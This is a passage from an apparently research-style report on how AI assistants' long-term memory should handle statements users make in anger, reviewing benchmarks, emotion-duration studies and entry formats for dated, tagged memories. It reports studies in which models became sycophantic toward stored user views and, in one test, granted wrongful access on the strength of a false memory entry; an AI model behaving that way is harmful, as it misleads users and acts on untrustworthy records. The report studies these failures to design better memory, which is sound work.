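A retraction in the same chat helps a great deal. When the simulated user in the study by Bensal and colleagues accepted the assistant's correction, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. If the user had typed "I don't really mean it, she's my sister" at half past one, the notes would probably have done much less damage. But the user may well have calmed down over breakfast, after closing the chat, so the assistant would not have seen a retraction.

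She might mention the reconciliation weeks later instead, while asking about something else. The memory system then has an old entry and a new one that contradicts it. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems on simulated conversations in which a user's preference changes. With the system A-Mem and the small model Qwen3-8B, both the old and the new preference reached the model in 98.6% of cases, but it answered correctly in only 24% of those. With Mem0, the same model was right 53% of the time when it received only the new preference and 26% when it received both.

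DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better but still followed the outdated preference in 22–49% of cases, depending on the memory system, compared with 16% when it could read the whole dialogue. A changed preference is different from anger that has passed, but the results are a good reason to replace "estranged from sister" when evidence against it turns up, rather than store "had dinner with sister" next to it and leave the model to infer which is current.

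### Reading new feelings through an old profile

An entry can also change what a model takes the user to be feeling. The nearest evidence comes from *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 models took a standard test of emotional understanding designed for people. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels. The right answer is joy, but in the paper's illustration, information about the user in memory leads the model to choose pride or relief. That information should make no difference, because it describes the user, not Kevin.

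The researchers invented 30 people and wrote two profiles of each, one with money, connections and a supportive background and one without. They removed nine of the 42 questions because reviewers thought the right answer might depend on a person's background. They then asked each model the same questions with no profile, with the advantaged profiles and with the disadvantaged ones.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a profile, 80.1% with the advantaged profiles and 77.4% with the disadvantaged ones. Llama 3.2 90B fell furthest, from 84.9% to 64.9% and 62.2%. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 84.9% to 81.6% and 76.6%. By the paper's count, the profiles made a statistically significant difference in 11 of the 15 models, but several of the shifts were tiny. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, lost less than two points. GPT-OSS 20B gained about six. Each of the 33 questions is worth three points, so shifts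 of a point or two mean very little, but drops of 10 or 20 points are harder to dismiss. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier.

The profiles in this test contain social facts, not feelings, so applying the result to the example is an extrapolation, though a plausible one. If a note about the user's income can change how a model interprets a stranger's promotion, a note about her state of mind could change how it interprets her own messages. When she writes that she is nervous about the wedding, the model may respond to a problem she doesn't have. With "estranged from sister" in the prompt, it may attribute her nerves to the sister, and with "has low self-worth", it may treat ordinary nerves as another symptom.

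The entry about self-worth also turns how the user felt on her worst night into a description of who she is. If she asks in October whether to apply for a promotion, the model might add reassurance she didn't ask for, or steer her towards something less demanding. In a milder case from *PersistBench*, a user who is nervous about meeting a partner's friends at a party wants some conversation starters. The user's stored memories include being bullied at school over an interest in science fiction. Models suggested talking about private hobbies, including ones connected to the bullying.

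It is less clear whether a model would go as far as agreeing with "I ruin everything I touch". Jain and colleagues defined the sycophancy they measured as mirroring a user's positive self-image. Pulipaka and colleagues' example of a model validating someone's identity involves a famous interior designer, whose taste models praise at the expense of a junior colleague. A tendency to flatter would make a model less likely to endorse a harsh self-judgement, while a tendency to agree would make it more likely to. None of the five studies tests which tendency is stronger, or how people are affected when a later answer brings up an old low point.

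### What remembered feelings are good for

If the user really had broken with her sister years ago, the same entry would spare her from explaining the break whenever a family occasion came up. Without it, the assistant might hurt her by suggesting her sister as a bridesmaid. Similarly, someone whose wife has died shouldn't have to remind the assistant every time they ask for help with Christmas.

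People who use AI for emotional support seem to value this. Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed 1,343 such users in seven countries in November 2025. Of the qualities in the survey, personalization was the strongest positive predictor of how much people felt they benefited (standardized coefficient 0.31). People who rated personalization one standard deviation higher rated the benefits about 0.31 standard deviations higher, with the other qualities held equal. Personalization also predicted trust (0.26), but less strongly than privacy did (0.49). The paper cites earlier work in which users named the lack of memory across sessions as a main shortcoming of mental health chatbots.

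This is only a correlation, and people who like their assistant may rate everything about it more highly. Personalization also covers much more than remembered feelings, and its link with perceived benefit was weaker among people aged 45 and over. The survey suggests that an assistant that forgot everything emotional would lose something its users care about, but it doesn't show that remembering a bad night helps anyone.

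Fixes applied when the model reads its memories tend to lose useful ones too. Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. At the strictest setting, average leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but models failed to use helpful memories 97% of the time, up from 20%. Xiang and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. This helped in some set-ups when memory conflicted with the evidence, but performance on questions that called for personalization dropped by 13 to 21 points.

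Changing what goes into memory has worked better so far. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's short notes with a summary of the whole conversation that preserved who said what. Sycophancy on the moral dilemmas fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate recall test rose from 73.6% to 75.7%. They don't recommend the summaries as a finished replacement, because nothing reconciles an old summary with a newer one that contradicts it.

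## Sorting what the user said and wording each entry

Even if the summary keeps more of the 1 a.m. chat, the assistant still has to decide what to write about the sister. The assistant shouldn't discount everything the user typed, because she knew who was staying in her spare room even though she was furious. Anger undermines some kinds of statements more than others, so the first task is to sort them.

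Most of what people say in a heated conversation falls into six kinds: events and circumstances, judgements of other people, judgements of oneself, plans, instructions to the assistant, and signs of danger. Sentence (a) from the example contains two of these kinds, so the table splits it.

| What the user wrote | Kind | What to do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) "My sister is poison…" | Judgement of another person | If stored, record it as something she said, never as a fact about the sister |
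| (a) "…and I'm done with her for good" | Plan | Record what she said she would do; the sisters are not yet estranged |
| (b) "She's staying here until Friday" | Circumstance | Record as a fact, with the end date |
| (c) "Never mention her again" | Instruction | Follow it now; later, don't raise the sister unless the user does |
| (d) "I ruin everything I touch" | Judgement of oneself | Never turn it into a trait |
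| (e) "I'm quitting my job tomorrow" | Plan | Leave any entry about her current job in place |
| (f) "I don't see the point of going on" | Sign of danger | Respond in the chat and keep it out of the ordinary profile |

Sentence (b) is the easiest, because being angry with someone doesn't make you wrong about how long they are staying. Reports of events need a little more care, because people exaggerate when they are angry. "She hasn't called me in a year" might mean that she forgot a birthday.

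The word "poison" doesn't describe anything specific that the sister did. The assistant knows only that the user said it. Sentence (d) has the further problem that only the user can confirm it, and her mood that night affected how she saw herself.

"I'm quitting my job tomorrow" and "I'm done with her for good" are both plans, although the second sounds like a report. A plan should not replace an existing entry until it has happened, however firmly the user states it. The user who plans to quit tomorrow still has a job until she resigns. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) builds this rule into a memory system. In its example, "Thinking about moving to London" leaves the entry "lives in Istanbul" in place, while "moved to London" replaces it. An angry plan is harder to spot because it lacks a phrase like "thinking about".

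The assistant should follow the instruction in (c) immediately, since the user decides what her assistant brings up. What the instruction covers in September is less clear. Read broadly, it would make the assistant refuse to write the sister a wedding note even when the user asks for one, while a narrow reading would only keep the assistant from raising the subject itself. The narrow reading inconveniences the user very little if she has forgotten the quarrel, and it still protects her if she hasn't.

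Sentence (f) belongs with signs of danger, even though it could be read as a judgement about life in general. Missing a real risk is much worse than asking a needless question. What to keep in memory for safety is a separate matter.

### Sorting statements, not conversations

Mullick and Tüzün argue for sorting each fact separately from the message it came in. Someone who mentions changing her last name while updating her insurance paperwork has told the assistant about her identity, even though the message is about an errand. Similarly, if the assistant labeled the whole 1 a.m. chat "venting", it would throw out Friday along with "poison".

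Their system sorts facts by topic into ten categories, such as relationships, health, hobbies and obligations, plus an eleventh for everything else. They left out emotional state because mood affects facts of every kind. That seems right, and it suggests treating anger as a label on an entry instead of as a seventh kind of statement. But sorting by topic isn't enough for a heated conversation. The system keeps a relationship on record until the user explicitly ends it, as in "Broke up with Alex", and an angry "I'm done with her for good" looks very much like that.

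The exact number of categories probably matters little. When Mullick and Tüzün varied the number of categories with their own rules, the benefit levelled off at about seven. Replacing the categories with three generic rules barely changed the share of correct answers, but made-up answers rose from 12% to 24%. This evidence is indirect because the benchmark tests whether a system can tell current facts from outdated ones and doesn't focus on anger. The sorting was also imperfect. In a check by three judges, agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even with the full session to read.

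A model also needs the surrounding conversation to sort a remark. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how memory affects the variety of a model's answers, uses a prompt that screens extracted memories for stable preferences and rejects those that reflect a "transient emotion" or a physical or mental state. That is the right distinction, but the screening model is given only one memory and a supporting quotation, without the rest of the chat. On its own, "Never mention her again" looks like an unusually clear and stable preference, even if the user said it in a passing mood.

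### From "User hates sister" to a dated statement

Once the assistant has sorted a statement, it should word the entry as a report of what the user said and when. "On 3 May, after a quarrel, user said she was done with her sister" will still be true in ten years, whereas "User hates sister" may be false by the next morning. The dated entry also tells a later model how old the remark is and that it followed a quarrel, which are both good reasons for caution.

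*Significant Other AI* (Park, 2026) proposes a similar separation between memory for specific events, including their emotional tone, and memory for facts about the user. Under this scheme, the quarrel belongs in memory for events. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments.

The date, the occasion and the word "said" in the longer entry form a context tag, a label stored with an entry that records when the user made the statement, what state they were in and whose words the entry uses. A system can also store this information in separate fields, as in this small record format, filled in for two of the statements.

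| Field | Sentence (a) | Sentence (b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Sunday 3 May 2026, 1 a.m. | Sunday 3 May 2026, 1 a.m. |
| Speaker's words or inference | User's words: "My sister is poison and I'm done with her for good" | User's words: "She's staying here until Friday" |
| State at the time | Had just quarrelled with her sister | Had just quarrelled with her sister; no bearing on this statement |
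| Subject | User's plans for the relationship | Sister's visit |
| Confidence that it will hold | Low | High until Friday 8 May |
| Review date | 10 May | 8 May |

The confidence field should record how likely the statement is to hold once the user is calm. If it recorded how sure the system is of her words, sentence (a) would be rated "high" because she typed it, and the rating would give no warning. The review date is when the system should look at the entry again. How long an entry should last depends on the rules for waiting and expiry.

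Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, proposes a record with four fields: the claim, its source, its certainty and the date when it held. The certainty field can say "asserted", "hedged", "rumor" or "unverified". These labels work well for hearsay about a colleague's promotion, but "I'm done with her for good" would count as asserted because furious people don't hedge. So a record for heated conversations also needs a field for the user's emotional state.

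*Memory Bear AI Memory Science Engine for Multimodal Affective Intelligence* describes an engine that records emotional state, along with the source and its reliability, the context, the intensity and the time. These fields resemble those in the table, but the engine treats intensity as a reason to keep a memory, while in this report it is a reason for doubt.

*REMORA* (2026), a voice assistant that helps people recall past conversations, stores the user's exact words, a summary and a pointer to the place in the transcript. The answering model reads the summary, and the exact words show users what a memory is based on. Keeping the exact words also protects against bad guesses. If a user says "I'm quitting my job tomorrow" at 1 a.m. on a Sunday, "tomorrow" might mean Sunday or Monday, and an entry that says only "resigning on 4 May" hides the ambiguity.

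A blank field can mislead the model that reads it. The memory system Graphiti has a field for when a fact stops being valid. When Panthi and colleagues displayed the empty field as "valid until: not set", every model they tested judged facts that sounded temporary more likely to still hold. That is why the record for sentence (b) includes an explicit note that the quarrel has no bearing on it.

### Recognizing the feeling and its target

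To record the user's emotional state, a system has to recognize it and work out whom the feeling is about. The most direct test of this is *MemEmo*, the benchmark in which memory systems rarely updated emotional memories correctly. Its typical invented user has about 2,000 turns of dialogue across 95 sessions, with emotion labels drawn from a list of 49.

The five systems had to extract emotions, update them, answer questions about them, and deal with conflicts between old and new feelings. GPT-4o-mini graded the results.

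| System | Names the emotion | Emotion, target and polarity (F1) | Correct update decisions | Correct answers to questions | Resolves conflicts as expected | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mem0 | 14% | 0.01 | 1% | 50% | 4% | 28% |
| Letta | 19% | 0.11 | 5% | 62% | 6% | 33% |
| MemOS | 11% | 0.04 | 2% | 58% | 14% | 33% |
| Mirix | 58% | 0.30 | 21% | 63% | 7% | 43% |
| MemoBase | 62% | 0.18 | 26% | 58% | 3% | 38% |

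MemoBase named the emotion correctly 62% of the time, but its F1 score was only 0.18 when it also had to get the target and polarity (whether the feeling is positive or negative) right. F1 combines how much of what a system extracted was right with how much of the right material it found, and a perfect score is 1. In the example, the target distinguishes contempt for her sister in (a) from contempt for herself in (d), and she may type both within a few minutes. On a longer version of the test, with about a million tokens of conversation, overall scores fell to between 25% and 39%.

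As with conflicts, the extraction scores depend heavily on the grader. For extraction as a whole, GPT-4o-mini gave Mirix 0.55 and human graders gave it 0.30. DeepSeek-V3 gave all five systems between 0.13 and 0.15. There may also be more than one right answer, because the rules that generated the conversations link a quarrel to anger, hurt and sadness, and any of these could describe the user at 1 a.m. A model that read the full conversation scored 0.54 on extraction, about the same as the two best memory systems, so better storage alone wouldn't solve this.

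*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a better standard for comparison, the writers' own labels for what they had felt. Human annotators and language models both fell well short of matching those labels, though the models almost always did better than the humans. Giving the models demographic information about the writers helped only slightly.

These results are a good reason to describe the occasion and, where possible, leave the emotion unnamed. The transcript shows that the user wrote at 1 a.m. and had just quarrelled with her sister. The record above leaves out "angry" because that is an inference unless she said so herself.

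### When a later remark conflicts

Suppose the user mentions on 12 May that she had a pleasant dinner with her sister, which conflicts with a feeling recorded earlier. Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways to handle such a conflict. The system can overwrite the old feeling, tag the two entries as conflicting or changed, or keep both without comment.

Overwriting suits entries about circumstances, such as one that says the sister is staying, which the assistant has no use for once she has gone home. For the quarrel, tagging works better: "On 3 May, after a quarrel, user said she was done with her sister; on 12 May she described a pleasant dinner with her." This entry gives both events in order, so the answering model doesn't have to choose between two entries. Keeping both entries makes sense when the user's feelings depend on the situation, for example if she enjoys her sister's company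 except at family holidays.

Always preferring the user's newest feeling is risky. In an example from MemEmo, a user likes an investment fund for its stability, then loathes it a day later because it has collapsed. When the user asks how they feel about the fund now, the system should report the loathing. That is reasonable because the fund itself changed. But when a system writes to memory during a heated conversation, the newest remark is always the heated one, and the same rule would replace years of affection for a sister with "poison".

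Sometimes an assistant can't tell from memory which statement applies. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, built 541 such cases, in which a preference depends on context, behaviour swings back and forth, or sources disagree. Behaviour would swing back and forth if, for example, a user said in May that she was done with her sister, went on holiday with her in July, and said in August that she was done with her again.

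Models given the complete memories were better at noticing a conflict than at adjusting their advice or asking a useful question. When memory systems first had to extract the memories from conversations, they often kept the topic but lost the context, time or source needed to make sense of the conflict. Yang and colleagues also found that no fixed rule for resolving conflicts suited every case. The assistant does better to use the evidence it has to decide whether to commit to an answer, give a conditional one or ask the user. It can do this only if the entries include their dates and circumstances.

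### Keeping the tag through later rewriting

Kwon tested which formats survive when a system condenses its notes. The experiment used 60 claims, each written once with the source and certainty in labelled fields and once with them in brackets after the claim. A model then condensed each claim together with seven other notes into 25 words or fewer in total.

Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the qualification for 30% of the labelled records and 14% of the bracketed notes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it for 56% and 41%. The gap on Haiku was almost the same with sixty new claims, for which Kwon had registered a prediction in advance. Padding the bracketed note did not help. Full sentences did about as well as labelled fields, so "On 3 May, after a quarrel, user said…" is a defensible format, while "User is done with sister (after a quarrel)" is a poor one.

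Even the better format lost the qualification most of the time on Haiku. The test used extremely tight limits, and fields had only a small advantage when the model had more room. Fields also did badly when a claim had two sources that disagreed, because each field has only one slot. Sentences (a) and (b) are in tension in a similar way, so the record for (a) could include an extra field for evidence against it.

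One clear advantage of fields is that a simple program can check them. For example, Kwon's checker rejects a record with an empty source field if the original names a speaker. A checker for heated conversations could confirm that the entry has a date and that the quoted words appear in the transcript.

Telling the writing model to be careful is less dependable. Panthi and colleagues found that telling models to preserve the tense and form of the user's verbs eliminated the loss for two models, helped others less, and made two worse. They then had DeepSeek V4 Flash write 120 temporary-sounding facts both as free text and as a record containing the user's words, a short version of the fact, its grammatical form and the date. The free text lost the temporary form in 99 cases, while every record kept the user's words.

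### Whether the answering model acts on it

A tag that survives may still not affect the answer. Panthi and colleagues gave models a dated note and a request, and let them either use the remembered fact or check it with the user first. When the notes were eight months old, GLM-5.2 used the fact without checking for 64% of notes worded like "user works at Corvida" and 40% of those worded like "user is working at Corvida".

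Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller gap in the same direction, and Kimi K2.6 showed the reverse. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 checked every note at least a month old, and Gemma 4 31B never checked any.

An explicit date is a clearer signal than a verb form, but models don't always use that either. The models that used end dates reliably in the earlier task were shown when the note was written and could answer "unknown". In a task with neither the note's date nor that option, models relied on at least 59 of 60 facts whose stated end month had already passed. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the cause is uncertain. Still, it is easy to give the answering model today's date and tell it that it may say it doesn't know.

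*Manufactured Confidence* tested wording more directly, and its results cast doubt on entries like "user said she was done with her sister". In the test, an agent decided who could use parts of a computer system, and its memory falsely listed a colleague, Alice, as an administrator. The table shows how often five models wrongly granted access.

| Wording in memory | Requests wrongly granted |
| --- | --- |
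| Flat statement that Alice has administrator clearance | 81% on all five models |
| The same, with "a user states" | 47% on Claude Haiku, 79–81% on the others |
| Alice is "probably" an administrator | 0% on two models, 24–40% on the others |
| "A user thinks" she is | 0% on all five |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0–1% |

Attribution alone had little effect on most models. If this carries over to personal memories, writing "user said" will do little to stop a model from treating the break with the sister as settled. The assistant should also note that the statement may no longer be true: "On 3 May, just after a quarrel, user said she was done with her sister; not known whether she still feels that way."

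The warning probably belongs in the sentence itself. In a related test, a separate "unverified" label cut wrong decisions from 77% to 18% on Claude Sonnet, but made no difference on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen 2.5 72B. A reasonable design would store the information in fields and have the software turn them into a plain sentence that includes the warning when it adds the entry to the prompt.

This evidence is all indirect. The memories in these experiments concern things like jobs and access rights, and several of the models are old. Nobody appears to have tested whether adding "just after a quarrel" to a memory entry changes what an assistant writes to a user's sister.

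### Objections to tagging

A record of someone's emotional state is a sensitive inference. A list of dated entries marked "angry", "despairing" and "distraught" would be a mood diary that the user never agreed to keep. Dash and colleagues found that 28% of ChatGPT's memory entries contained personal data as defined by EU data protection law, and 7% contained data in specially protected categories, such as health and religion. ChatGPT had saved health information about 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

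Describing the occasion partly answers this objection. "After a quarrel" reveals less about the user's mind than "angry", and far less than "User has low self-worth", the kind of entry that careful wording should replace. But anyone who reads "1 a.m., after a quarrel" can guess how the user felt, and a dozen such tags would reveal a pattern. Any honest tag for sentence (d) would probably be intimate. If an entry is safe only with a description of the user's despair attached, the assistant should probably not write it.

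A tag can also discredit a statement that the user meant. Suppose she had spent three years considering a break with her sister, had discussed it with a therapist, and finally said it on the night of a quarrel. The tag "just after a quarrel" would be accurate, but it would make her decision look like an outburst. In September, the assistant might then draft a warm note to someone she has good reasons to avoid.

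*Manufactured Confidence* demonstrates this risk, at least for access decisions, where warnings made models less likely to rely on memories, whether true or false. When a correct memory was labeled "unverified", four of the five models passed 14% to 74% of the decisions to someone else. When the prompt told them not to trust the memory, all five did so every time.

One remedy is to record evidence that a statement will last as carefully as evidence that it won't. If the user wrote "I've thought about this for years", the entry should include those words. Another is to treat doubt as a reason to check, without assuming the opposite. In the access experiment, three models got every decision right once they could compare the memory with a reliable staff directory. With the wedding notes, the assistant could ask, "Should I write one for your sister too?" But here only the user can confirm the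 memory, and if she really has cut off her sister, she will have to explain it again, which the memory was meant to prevent.

The most serious objection to marking everything from a heated conversation as doubtful is that people are often angry because of something that really happened. If a user writes, "He hit me again tonight, and I'm done with him," the system would store a disclosure of violence with a note that the user was upset at the time. Many people who disclose abuse have had others dismiss them for being emotional, and the system would do the same in every later conversation that used the entry.

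Sorting the statements into events and plans helps here. "He hit me again tonight" reports an event, so the assistant should not record lower confidence in it because she is angry. Only "I'm done with him" is a plan that might change. If she is living with him a week later, the assistant can update what it knows about the relationship, but her return is no evidence that he didn't hit her. A pleasant dinner on 12 May shows that the sisters are speaking again, but not whether the user had good reason to be angry on 3 May.

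This works only if the disclosure is a clear report. A frightened user may write "he's a monster" or "I can't go home", and a system could easily file the first as a passing judgement and the second as a temporary living arrangement. An assistant also can't tell from wording alone whether a report is exaggerated or accurate. This is true of both "She hasn't called me in a year" and "He hit me again", but wrongly doubting a report of violence does far more harm than wrongly believing that a sister doesn't phone. An assistant that stores a report of harm should therefore record it with full confidence, however angry the wording. If a harsh judgement might conceal such a report, the assistant should ask about it during the chat, before writing the entry.

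## Waiting before storing, confirming later, and letting entries expire

A stored entry can appear in a model's prompt ten minutes later, however carefully the system words it. If the user opens a new chat on Monday morning to draft an update for her manager, the prompt may already include "On 3 May, just after a quarrel, user said she was done with her sister". The system could instead wait before storing the statement, to see whether she still means it. How long it should wait depends on how long strong feelings last and how people's judgements change once they calm down. Psychologists have studied both, but not in AI memory, so the evidence is indirect.

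### Why asking at 1 a.m. doesn't help

The assistant could simply ask the user, "Shall I remember that you've cut contact with your sister?" She would probably say yes.

That answer is worth little because of what the behavioural economist George Loewenstein calls the "hot-cold empathy gap", the tendency of people in one emotional state to misjudge what they will want in another. People in a hot state, such as anger or pain, underestimate how much it is affecting them and so overestimate how long their current preferences will last. People in a cold state underestimate how much a hot one would change them. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) explains that emotions temporarily change what people notice, how they interpret it and what they want, and that people have limited awareness of these changes. Her "yes" at 1 a.m. comes from the same state as the remark, so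 it adds almost no evidence.

The people who design memory systems have the same problem. Van Boven and colleagues argue that people predict someone else's reaction by first imagining their own. In one of their studies, students read about three hikers stranded without food in Alaska, and 79% said they had imagined themselves in the hikers' place. A calm engineer who reads "I'm done with her for good" may underestimate how strongly a quarrel affects people and mistake the sentence for a settled decision.

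A calm user can also be wrong. After a pleasant dinner with her sister, the user may underestimate how badly the next family holiday will go. Longing for someone can be a hot state too. A woman who has left a violent partner may see the relationship more clearly on the night she leaves than three weeks later, when she is lonely.

A more practical reason to prefer what people say when calm is that the assistant will use most entries in conversations about ordinary things, such as spreadsheets and guest lists, when the user will usually be calm. Her calm view is therefore the better guide to what she will want the assistant to assume. This applies to her plans and judgements, and is no reason to doubt her account of what happened.

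### How long anger and sadness last

Verduyn and Lavrijsen (2014), in *Which emotions last longest and why*, asked 233 high-school students to recall recent emotional episodes and estimate how long each had lasted. The researchers told half the students that an emotion ends when they first stop feeling it, and the other half that it ends when they have fully recovered from the event. These are the median durations for four of the 27 emotions:

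| Emotion | Until first no longer felt | Until full recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Hatred | 2 hours | 60 hours |
| Desperation | 2.3 hours | 24 hours |
| Sadness | 48 hours | 120 hours |

The two figures for anger are inconsistent, because nobody recovers fully before they first stop feeling angry. Different students supplied the two columns, and each median is based on only about 36 episodes, so the individual numbers are unreliable. The finding that sadness lasted significantly longer than each of the other 26 emotions is more reliable.

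Brans and Verduyn (2014), in *Intensity and Duration of Negative Emotions*, provide a better basis for a waiting time because they asked all 408 participants, who were first-year psychology students, about both anger and sadness. A typical episode of anger lasted about 2.5 hours, and one of sadness about 18 hours. Durations varied widely, and an episode one standard deviation longer than typical lasted about 26 hours for anger and eight days for sadness. These figures are converted from the logarithms in the paper.

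These figures give a rough estimate of how many episodes would outlast a given wait, assuming the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve.

| Time since the event | Anger still going | Sadness still going |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 17% | 45% |
| 3 days | 7% | 28% |
| 7 days | 4% | 17% |
| 14 days | 2% | 11% |

By this estimate, a week is long enough for most anger to pass, while sadness needs two weeks or more. Both figures are probably too low for a family quarrel, because Brans and Verduyn counted an emotion as over when the person first stopped feeling it and treated any return as a new episode. A user who calms down on Sunday and is furious again on Tuesday would count as having two short episodes.

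The waiting time should depend more on how important the event is than on how furious the user sounds. The correlation between the intensity and duration of anger was only 0.32, so intensity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in duration. Verduyn and Lavrijsen found that event importance and rumination (going over the same thoughts repeatedly) together accounted for 43% of the differences in duration between emotions. An assistant should therefore wait longer when the user has quarrelled with a sister than with a call centre.

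No single waiting time suits everyone. According to *Embedding Research on Emotion Duration in a Network Model*, negative episodes last longer in people who are prone to rumination, more neurotic or more depressed. A week may be too short for the people who most often tell an assistant that they ruin everything.

All these studies measured feelings, and a judgement can outlast the feeling that produced it. The user might stop being angry on Sunday afternoon and still not want to see her sister at Christmas. An assistant can use the durations to estimate when it becomes reasonable to start looking for her considered view, but not to predict what that view will be.

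### How many occasions it takes to see a trait

Waiting is less useful for a statement like "I ruin everything I touch". A memory entry about her self-worth would describe what she is usually like, and one calm evening is no better evidence of that than one bad night.

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to measure how much people's writing varies from one occasion to another. Their dataset, Chameleon, contains 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, with three posts from each person in three different forums. Software extracted psychological features from each post, and GPT-4o used them to fill in four questionnaires as if it were the author. This produced 26 scores per post, covering personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. The researchers then calculated what share of the variation in each score was stable:

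stable share = Var(trait) / [Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error)]

Var(trait) is the variance between people, Var(state) is the variance within one person across contexts, and Var(error) is measurement error. The average stable share was about 0.27, so nearly three quarters of the variation lay between posts by the same person. When the researchers sorted the posts into six psychological types, 95% of people had posts in at least two.

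Averaging over several occasions gives a better picture of the stable part. If r is the stable share on one occasion, the average of k occasions keeps all of r, while the rest, 1 − r, shrinks to (1 − r)/k. The stable share of the average is therefore r / [r + (1 − r)/k], which simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula from the theory of psychological testing:

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With r = 0.27, four occasions give 1.08/1.81, or about 0.60.

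| Occasions | Stable share of the average |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.75 |

Even after eight occasions, a quarter of the variation would reflect mood, circumstances and error. This is only an illustration, because the starting value of 0.27 is uncertain. A model inferred the scores, which nobody checked against the writers' own answers, and the unstable part mixes real changes of state with error. When Harry and colleagues extracted the features by two different methods, the two versions of the same score barely agreed (average correlation 0.06), though the overall shape of each post's profile was much more consistent (0.71).

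The researchers also say that their estimate is probably too high, because with only three posts per person some chance variation counts as a difference between people. The error could be serious. The average of three random scores has a third of the variance of a single score, so if the calculation didn't correct for chance, completely random data would give a stable share of (1/3)/(1/3 + 1), or 0.25. All 26 scales came out between 0.25 and 0.30. If there was no correction, the true share would be about 0.04, and averaging over eight occasions would raise it only to 0.25.

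Work by the psychologist Fleeson, which Harry and colleagues cite, provides some independent support for a value near 0.27. In that work, the stable share for the Big Five traits was typically between 0.20 and 0.40.

The formula also assumes that the occasions are independent. Ten messages on the same night count as one occasion, and eight chats that all follow quarrels mostly show what she is like after quarrels. An assistant should therefore not infer low self-worth by counting remarks like sentence (d), however many it collects. If she says calmly that she has struggled with confidence since school, that is much better evidence, because she is summarizing years of her own experience. For circumstances, such as the sister staying until Friday, one mention is usually enough.

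### The holding store

A holding store keeps a possible entry, unused for personalization, until it is confirmed or dropped. Circumstances and reports of events, such as the sister's visit, can go straight into memory, and any report of violence should. The entries that need to wait are mainly the user's plans and their judgements of other people. The following timetable is a reasonable starting point for the 1 a.m. chat, though nobody has tested it.

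| What the user wrote | On the night | What would confirm it | Otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) "I'm done with her for good" | Hold it | After 10 May, she calmly says that they no longer speak | Delete on 2 June, or sooner if she mentions friendly contact |
| (b) "She's staying here until Friday" | Write it | Nothing needed | Let it expire after Friday 8 May |
| (c) "Never mention her again" | Follow it at once | Nothing needed | Keep it until she lifts it |
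| (e) "I'm quitting my job tomorrow" | Hold it | She says that she has resigned | Delete on 10 May |

Remark (a) has two dates for different reasons. Before 10 May, a week after the quarrel, she may well still be angry, so repeating the remark would show little. After 2 June, the system has waited long enough and has no good reason to keep a record of what she said on a bad night.

The user should make the calm restatement unprompted, in a different conversation after the first date. Suppose that on 24 May she is planning a birthday party and writes, "It'll just be my parents, my sister and I don't speak any more." That would be enough, but a second furious message on 11 May should restart the week-long wait. Current memory systems are poor at identifying emotions, so the rule should rely where possible on things that are easier to check, such as the date and whether she mentioned her sister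 only in passing.

Actions are better evidence than restatements. "I handed in my notice this morning" confirms (e) immediately, even if she is still furious.

When the system promotes a held remark to an ordinary entry, it should use the calm wording. "On 24 May, user said that she and her sister no longer speak" is a fair entry. The system can then delete the original remark, including the word "poison".

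If she never mentions her sister again, her silence is weak evidence either way. They may have made up, or she may not like discussing her family with software. Deletion is the better default because wrongly keeping the remark is worse than wrongly deleting it. If the break is real and the remark is gone, she will have to explain what happened when the subject comes up, which may be painful. But if the system keeps a threat she never carried out, the assistant may act on it for months without her noticing.

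*Emergi-PersonaOS* has a more elaborate version of this review, which separates temporary fluctuations from lasting beliefs. The beliefs stay fixed while the agent works out its current state and replies. Afterwards, the system records what happened and develops possible revisions. For each one, it considers what caused the change, what the experience means and whether the revision fits later behaviour. A revision takes effect only after review, and it must have enough evidence from events and a stated scope. The system keeps each revision's source and version history, and it can reconsider rejected or postponed revisions.

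An assistant's memory entries should also have a stated scope. A user's calm remark about leaving her sister off a birthday list better supports an entry about that birthday than one about the whole relationship. But when a real user's angry remark fails review, the system should delete it rather than keep it as a rejected revision. Emergi-PersonaOS keeps rejected revisions, but it manages an artificial agent's own personality, and its demonstration used dialogue from a television character, who has no privacy to protect. The paper also mentions two systems that are similarly cautious with user profiles. CORE separates evidence in the current message from changes to the lasting profile, and PersonaTree links each claim to its evidence and is conservative about what it stores.

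A holding store may not be worth the trouble. If the user says in June that she and her sister don't speak, the system can write an entry from that sentence alone. The store helps mainly when a later remark is too brief to make sense by itself, such as "still nothing from her", or when it matters that the break has lasted since May. It also requires the product to keep a list of the harshest things its users have said, if only for a month. A small product would get most of the benefit by never storing plans and judgements made in anger and waiting for calm ones.

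If the assistant waits to store anything, a user who returns the next morning, still upset, also has to tell the story again. A short entry about the event mostly solves this, such as "On 3 May, user had a quarrel with her sister, who is visiting." It lets the assistant pick up the conversation without storing a judgment about the relationship, and it can expire within a couple of weeks.

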